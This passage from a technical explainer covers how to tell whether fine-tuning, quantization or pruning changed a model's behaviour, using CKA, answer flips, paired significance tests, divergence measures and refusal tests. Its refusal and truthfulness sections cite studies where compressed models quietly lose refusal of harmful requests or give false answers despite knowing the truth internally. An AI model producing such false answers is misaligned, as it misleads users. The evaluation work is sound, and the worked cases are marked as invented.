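| Change in output features | −0.92 | −0.94 |
| Relative change in weights | −0.84 | −0.88 |

CKA ranked the runs almost perfectly, while the signed change in entropy was a poor guide. Results for the learning rates that Xia chose on validation images show why:

| Task and method | Target accuracy | Entropy change | CKA | Retained, CIFAR-100 | Retained, Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
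| EuroSAT, full | 97.2% | +0.99% | 0.802 | 41.2% | 83.6% |
| EuroSAT, LoRA | 95.2% | +0.98% | 0.900 | 86.4% | 99.0% |
| Pets, full | 88.3% | −1.90% | 0.676 | 21.8% | 39.7% |
| Pets, LoRA | 89.9% | −0.35% | 0.935 | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| DTD, full | 71.8% | +1.87% | 0.743 | 21.4% | 33.8% |
| DTD, LoRA | 71.2% | +0.86% | 0.945 | 85.0% | 87.4% |
| GTSRB, full | 94.6% | −5.96% | 0.711 | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| GTSRB, LoRA | 80.8% | −2.52% | 0.876 | 67.2% | 97.6% |

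On EuroSAT, full fine-tuning and LoRA raised attention entropy by almost the same amount, but LoRA retained twice as much CIFAR-100 accuracy. CKA distinguished the two methods, but no single CKA threshold can be used to decide whether a change is benign. Full fine-tuning on pets gave a lower CKA than full fine-tuning on traffic signs, yet the pet models retained three times as much of their CIFAR-100 accuracy.

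### Why the sign follows the task

The last six layers accounted for a median of 93% of the overall entropy change, and their contribution always had the same sign as the total. It was positive in seven of eight EuroSAT configurations and in none of the eight pet configurations. Xia's explanation is that the evidence for land use is spread over the whole satellite image, while a pet's breed depends on one object. Training would therefore widen attention for land use and narrow it for pets, regardless of what else the model forgets.

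Xia stated this explanation before running the new tasks, predicting wider attention on textures and narrower attention on traffic signs. The last six layers changed as predicted in seven of eight texture configurations and all eight traffic-sign configurations. This is good support, although random guesses would get both directions right a quarter of the time. Factors other than the task also affect attention width. Full fine-tuning on EuroSAT at the highest learning rate narrowed attention, and in ViT-B/16 the last six layers widened attention in three of the six pet configurations.

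Xia's April results were more encouraging, with higher entropy accompanying higher CIFAR-100 accuracy across 40 runs on each task. The correlation was 0.61 on EuroSAT and 0.90 on pets. These figures don't contradict the November result, because the April study calculated them separately for each task. Nearly all the pet runs narrowed attention, and those that narrowed it most lost the most CIFAR-100 accuracy. The relation doesn't hold when the tasks are pooled. In the table above, full fine-tuning on EuroSAT widened attention and retained 41.2%, while LoRA on pets narrowed it slightly and retained 97.7%.

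Even with the task and method fixed, the direction of the correlation between entropy and retention has to be learned from earlier runs. Its average strength was 0.86 when Xia ignored the sign, but 0.39 when the sign had to be the same for every group. CKA scored 0.79 on that stricter test.

Ignoring the sign of the entropy change isn't a safe solution. Among EuroSAT runs with nearly equal validation accuracy, the run selected by the size of the entropy change retained 24.0%, compared with 50.1% for the run selected by CKA and an average of 41.2% for random selection. On textures, however, selecting by entropy or by CKA gave the same run.

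CKA was already as informative after the first of six training epochs, with a correlation of 0.959, so a practitioner could measure it early and stop runs that have drifted too far. For finished models, Xia averaged the weights of fully fine-tuned EuroSAT models with the original weights. This raised retention from 43.9% to 90.8%, with 94.5% accuracy on the target task.

These results come from short training runs on one family of image models, with no quantized or pruned models and no language models. The core runs covered only 16 distinct configurations, which were enough to separate CKA from signed entropy but not from the change in output features or weights. CKA has an advantage over attention partly because it measures features that lead directly to the model's answer, but this can't be the whole explanation, since CKA still reached 0.92 when Xia used only the first four layers. Xia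 did not test whether changes in attention or features caused the forgetting.

### Which answers survived?

Two models with the same accuracy can get different questions right, as the first section showed, but their accuracies limit how many correct answers they can share. Suppose both models get 60 of 100 questions right. They can share at most 60 correct answers. They must share at least 20, because the reference model's 40 wrong answers leave room for only 40 of the changed model's 60 correct ones. If the accuracies are $A_0$ and $A_1$ and the models both answer a share $C$ of the questions correctly, then

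$$\max(0,\; A_0 + A_1 - 1) \;\le\; C \;\le\; \min(A_0, A_1)$$

Rababah and colleagues call $C$, the share of questions that both models answer correctly, correctness agreement. If the models' accuracies are $A_0$ and $A_1$, the share of answers that switch between right and wrong is $A_0 + A_1 - 2C$. For two models with 60% accuracy, this share can be anything from 0 to 80%.

The table shows these formulas applied to three of their results for Q6_K, a 6-bit format. ARC consists of school science questions, and Winogrande tasks involve choosing which of two nouns fits a sentence.

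| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Possible agreement | Measured agreement | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC | 80.8% | 71.0% | 51.8–71.0% | 68.2% | 15.4% |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 45.7% | 47.6% | 0–45.7% | 43.6% | 6.1% |
| Vicuna-7B, Winogrande | 52.0% | 52.0% | 4.0–52.0% | 29.4% | 45.2% |

The highest agreement in the paper is 68.2%, on ARC, from which the paper infers that 31.8% of the decisions flipped. But the 31.8% includes the 16.4% of questions that both models got wrong, so only 15.4% switched between right and wrong.

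The Winogrande result is suspicious. Two unrelated models that each got 52% right would agree on about 27% of the questions, so the measured 29.4% is close to chance. Agreement was just as low at 8 bits. Rounding to 6 or 8 bits shouldn't make a copy almost independent of its original, even on questions where both are guessing. A more likely cause is a difference in how the researchers scored the original model, as the earlier section on quantization suggested for perplexity. Scoring the original model twice, once in the changed model's software, would reveal this.

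Dutta and colleagues began the practice of counting switched answers, or flips, in 2024. Their count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another. Including these would have raised the count by roughly 20 to 40% on multiple-choice tests. They also showed that flips occur without quantization. When they added random noise to the weights of Llama 3 8B, 8.2% of its answers on the GSM8K mathematics problems flipped, while accuracy only fell from 49.4% to 49.0%.

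### Shifts and churn

Whether flips that cancel out matter depends on the use. A bank that has approved a model's answers one by one needs those answers to stay the same, but a service that cares only about its overall error rate can accept many changes if they balance. It helps to report both the share of items that changed, often called churn, and the net change in the error rate.

Quantization can change a model's responses to individual requests without a clear shift in its overall behaviour. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared three chat models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, with their quantized copies. An automatic judge labelled whether each reply complied with a harmful request. In the 8-bit copies, 3 to 10% of the labels changed, but the compliance rate moved by at most 1.2 percentage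 points, and none of these shifts was statistically significant. Running the same weights twice produced identical text. The label changes in an 8-bit copy can therefore serve as a noise floor for judging other changes in behaviour.

The usual test for a net shift is McNemar's. Let $b$ be the number of items that the changed model loses and $c$ the number it gains. If the change has no overall direction, each of the $b + c$ changed items is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. In one of Kaya's tests, 4-bit quantization made Llama-3.2-3B stop complying with 54 of 400 harmful requests and start complying with 13. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million.

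*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided version to look only for losses. It detected a drop of 0.79 percentage points in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct after quantization of the cache and the attention computation (p = 0.000017). A loss that small may be real but still within the user's margin.

The reverse mistake is to treat a non-significant result as proof that nothing changed. A test on 30 prompts will miss most losses. To show that a change is benign, the whole plausible range of the shift has to lie inside the margin. For $N$ items, an approximate 90% interval is

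$$\frac{c - b}{N} \;\pm\; \frac{1.645}{N}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}\,}$$

Kaya accepts two models as equivalent if this interval lies entirely within 5 points of zero. With 20% churn and no net shift, meeting that criterion requires at least 217 prompts. A 1-point margin would require about 5,400.

### Changes in bias that averages hide

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with five quantized versions of each on 13 tests of social bias. Up to 21% of responses changed between biased and unbiased even when the overall bias score did not change significantly. The model's uncertainty strongly predicted these changes, which occurred in 10 to 20% of highly uncertain responses but less than 2% of confident ones on most tests.

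The 21% figure comes from open-ended conversations that an automatic classifier labelled. The researchers found that this classifier reported too many changes on two of the other open-ended tests, so the figure may be too high. When models chose from fixed options, 13 to 14% of responses changed on two of the tests.

Opposite changes for different groups can also cancel out in the average. Across the quantized versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased responses about short people fell by 10.3% and those about men rose by 7%. The paper's most extreme figures, −14.1% and +18.6%, come from two models, although it presents them as changes within one model. If equal treatment is one of the named behaviours, each group needs its own paired test.

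### From output divergence to changed tokens

A paired behavioural test needs prompts for each behaviour. Comparing next-token probabilities on saved text takes less work. Dutta and colleagues found that KL divergence ranked compressed models almost exactly as flips did on one knowledge test, with a correlation of 0.981. This result doesn't show that a given KL divergence means the same thing for every model and text.

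Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 models with their originals. The study counted how often the most probable next token changed. Total variation predicted this well. For next-token distributions $p$ and $q$ at one position, it is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v |p_v - q_v|$$

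The share of top tokens that changed was a median of 1.05 times the average total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.03 therefore means that about 3% of the top tokens changed. The ratio fell below one on computer code for two models that Felicio tested later.

Converting average KL divergence into the share of top tokens that changed required taking its square root and multiplying by a factor that ranged from 0.13 to 0.57, depending on the model and the text. An average divergence of 0.01 nats could therefore mean that 1.3% to 5.7% of the top tokens had changed. The factor varies mainly because reports average KL over tokens before the square root is taken. If 100 tokens each have a divergence of 0.01, the average of their square roots is 0.1. If one token has a divergence of 1 and the other 99 have none, the average divergence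 is still 0.01, but the average of the square roots is only 0.01.

Neither measure shows what happens once the changed model generates its own text. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, tested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics. Mild quantization largely preserved its accuracy. With 3-bit AWQ quantization, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0% and the average answer grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. The 3-bit model had reached the right solution and then abandoned it in 139 of its 265 wrong answers, compared with 19 of 72 before quantization. A behavioural test of a reasoning model should therefore have the model generate its own answers, and should record their length as well as their correctness.

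### Refusal and truthfulness after compression

Compression can change how often a model refuses harmful requests, in either direction. On the 400 requests mentioned above, Kaya found that 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied 10.3 points less often than the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. In a different test, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B complied with harmful requests 6.2 points more often according to the automatic judge. The increase was 19.4 points when measured with human labels, with a wide interval of 6 to 33. The third model showed no significant shift in either test.

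Kaya then checked whether any error of the same size would have had the same effect. Shuffled or random errors produced average shifts close to zero. Scaling the real rounding error up or down changed compliance almost in proportion. With half the real error, Llama's compliance fell by 5.8 points, but its ability to predict ordinary text barely changed, so a perplexity check would probably have missed the drop. A 4-bit llama.cpp format, Q4_K_M, did not shift either of the two affected models, so the number of bits doesn't predict the result.

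Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of model and number format for losses of safety that quality scores miss. In ten of them, text quality was rated stable while refusal of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points. Kadadekar counted any improvement in quality as stable, and in four of the ten the quality score rose by more than 2 points. A 2-point limit on changes in either direction would have flagged those four and one more, whose score fell by 2.1 points, but the other five would still have passed.

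The two studies got conflicting results for the same base model. After GPTQ, Llama 3.2 3B refused 21 points less often in Kadadekar's study but complied 5 points less often in Kaya's. They used different prompts and different quantized files, so both results could be right. Someone deploying a quantized model should test the exact file they will use.

Internal measures were poor substitutes for testing behaviour in both studies. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream closely tied to refusal. In Kaya's study, quantized copies moved along this direction even when their behaviour stayed the same. In Kadadekar's study, the direction was almost unchanged in models that had largely stopped refusing.

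Attention measures may also miss harmful changes. *Localizing Safety Alignment (2026)* copied weight matrices from models trained to refuse into versions without that training. Refusal transferred mainly with the MLP weights, not the attention weights. The experiments cover only two pairs of models, but they suggest that a model could lose much of its refusal behaviour with little direct change in its attention.

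Tests of truthfulness show a similar gap between a model's internal state and its output. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) tested models quantized to between 4 and 2 bits. The models still distinguished true statements from false ones in their internal representations, but misleading prompts easily led them to give false answers.

### A decision procedure

Whether a change is benign depends on the results of the behavioural test. The attention measurements help explain a failure and can reveal behaviours missing from the first list.

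1. Name the behaviours, and fix a test and a margin for each.
2. Compare the reference model with itself to get the noise floor of every head, then run both models on the same tokens.
3. Measure Jensen-Shannon divergence and sink mass for each head. If no head exceeds its noise floor, attention on the probe set has not measurably changed. Go straight to step 6, because values or MLPs may still have changed.
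4. Look separately at heads already known to matter for the named behaviours, however small their drift.
5. Restore the reference patterns in the suspect heads of the changed model, with unaffected heads as controls. Measure how much of any lost logit difference returns.
6. Run the paired test for every behaviour. Report losses, gains and the 90% interval.

If every interval lies within its margin, the change is benign for the listed behaviours. If any interval lies wholly beyond its margin, the change is not benign. Otherwise the result is undecided, and settling it usually requires more test items.

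The paired test's result takes precedence over a causal test's. If restoring an attention pattern has no effect but the model fails on long documents, the failure is real and something other than that pattern caused it. A head may also have a strong effect on ten carefully built prompts but none in ordinary use.

### The procedure applied to three cases

The figures in these cases are invented.

A company fine-tunes a chat model to extract clauses from contracts. Sixty of its 1,024 heads drift far above the noise floor, and most of them have moved attention from the sink to headings and defined terms. Extraction has improved. The company accepts a loss of up to 2 points on general knowledge and long-context recall, and up to 5 on refusal:

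| Behaviour | Items | Lost | Gained | Shift and 90% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 3,000 | 120 | 126 | +0.2 (−0.7 to +1.1) |
| Long-context recall | 500 | 8 | 6 | −0.4 (−1.6 to +0.8) |
| Refusal | 600 | 20 | 17 | −0.5 (−2.2 to +1.2) |

All three intervals are within their margins, so the drift, though large, is benign for these behaviours. Restoring the original patterns might even make extraction worse, because the new attention to headings may be what the model learned in training. Nobody tested translation, so this conclusion doesn't cover it.

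A hospital quantizes a model that reads doses from long patient records. The average drift in attention is barely above the noise floor, and scores on general tests are unchanged. Three heads that earlier tests had linked to copying numbers each have a divergence of 0.08 nats, but together they add less than 0.0003 nats to the average over 1,024 heads. Restoring their original patterns recovers 80% of the lost logit difference, while restoring three control heads recovers 2%. On 400 records, the quantized model gets 46 doses wrong that the original got right and 6 right that the original got wrong, so accuracy falls by 10 points. The change isn't benign, even though nearly all of the attention is intact. Average entropy also looked normal in the pruned GPT-2 model whose heads attended to the wrong name. The hospital could store the affected layers in more bits and repeat every test, including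 those the model passed.

Suppose a developer downloads a pruned and retrained chat model. Most of its heads have drifted, and no one has mapped a circuit for refusal. Inserting the reference model's attention patterns makes the output worse, which could mean either that the new patterns are useful or that retraining changed the values they work with. The developer tests 80 refusal prompts. The changed model fails to refuse 5 that the reference refused and refuses 3 that the reference did not, so the refusal rate shifts by −2.5 points, with an interval from −8.3 to +3.3. With a margin of 5 points, this result doesn't establish whether the change is benign. At the same rates, the developer would need about 430 prompts to show that the loss is within the margin.

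### Which thresholds have evidence behind them

Researchers chose many of the cut-offs in this field so that they could classify results. These cut-offs can be reasonable, but they are not established standards. Kadadekar proposes a screening score based on changes in how refusals begin. Its cut-off flagged all ten dangerous combinations, but Kadadekar tuned it on the same set, so it needs to be tested on other models.

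| Threshold or rule | Standing |
|---|---|
| A head's drift must exceed its own noise floor | The floor is a measurement; the percentile, such as the 99th, is a convention |
| A fixed limit on entropy change or Jensen-Shannon divergence | No established value; the CLIP results count against a fixed limit on entropy |
| Higher CKA means less forgetting | Supported as a ranking in one family of image models; no established pass mark |
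| Total variation roughly equals the share of changed top tokens | Supported in 19 language models, with exceptions on code |
| A fixed limit on the KL divergence of outputs | No universal value, because the same divergence can mean very different numbers of changed tokens |
| Behaviour is safer at 8 bits than at 4 | Supported by Kaya and by Hua and colleagues, but not a guarantee for a particular file |
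| A p-value below 0.05 | Convention |
| Equivalence within 5 points | Kaya's choice |
| Quality down by at most 2 points while refusal falls by at least 10 | Kadadekar's definition of a hidden danger |
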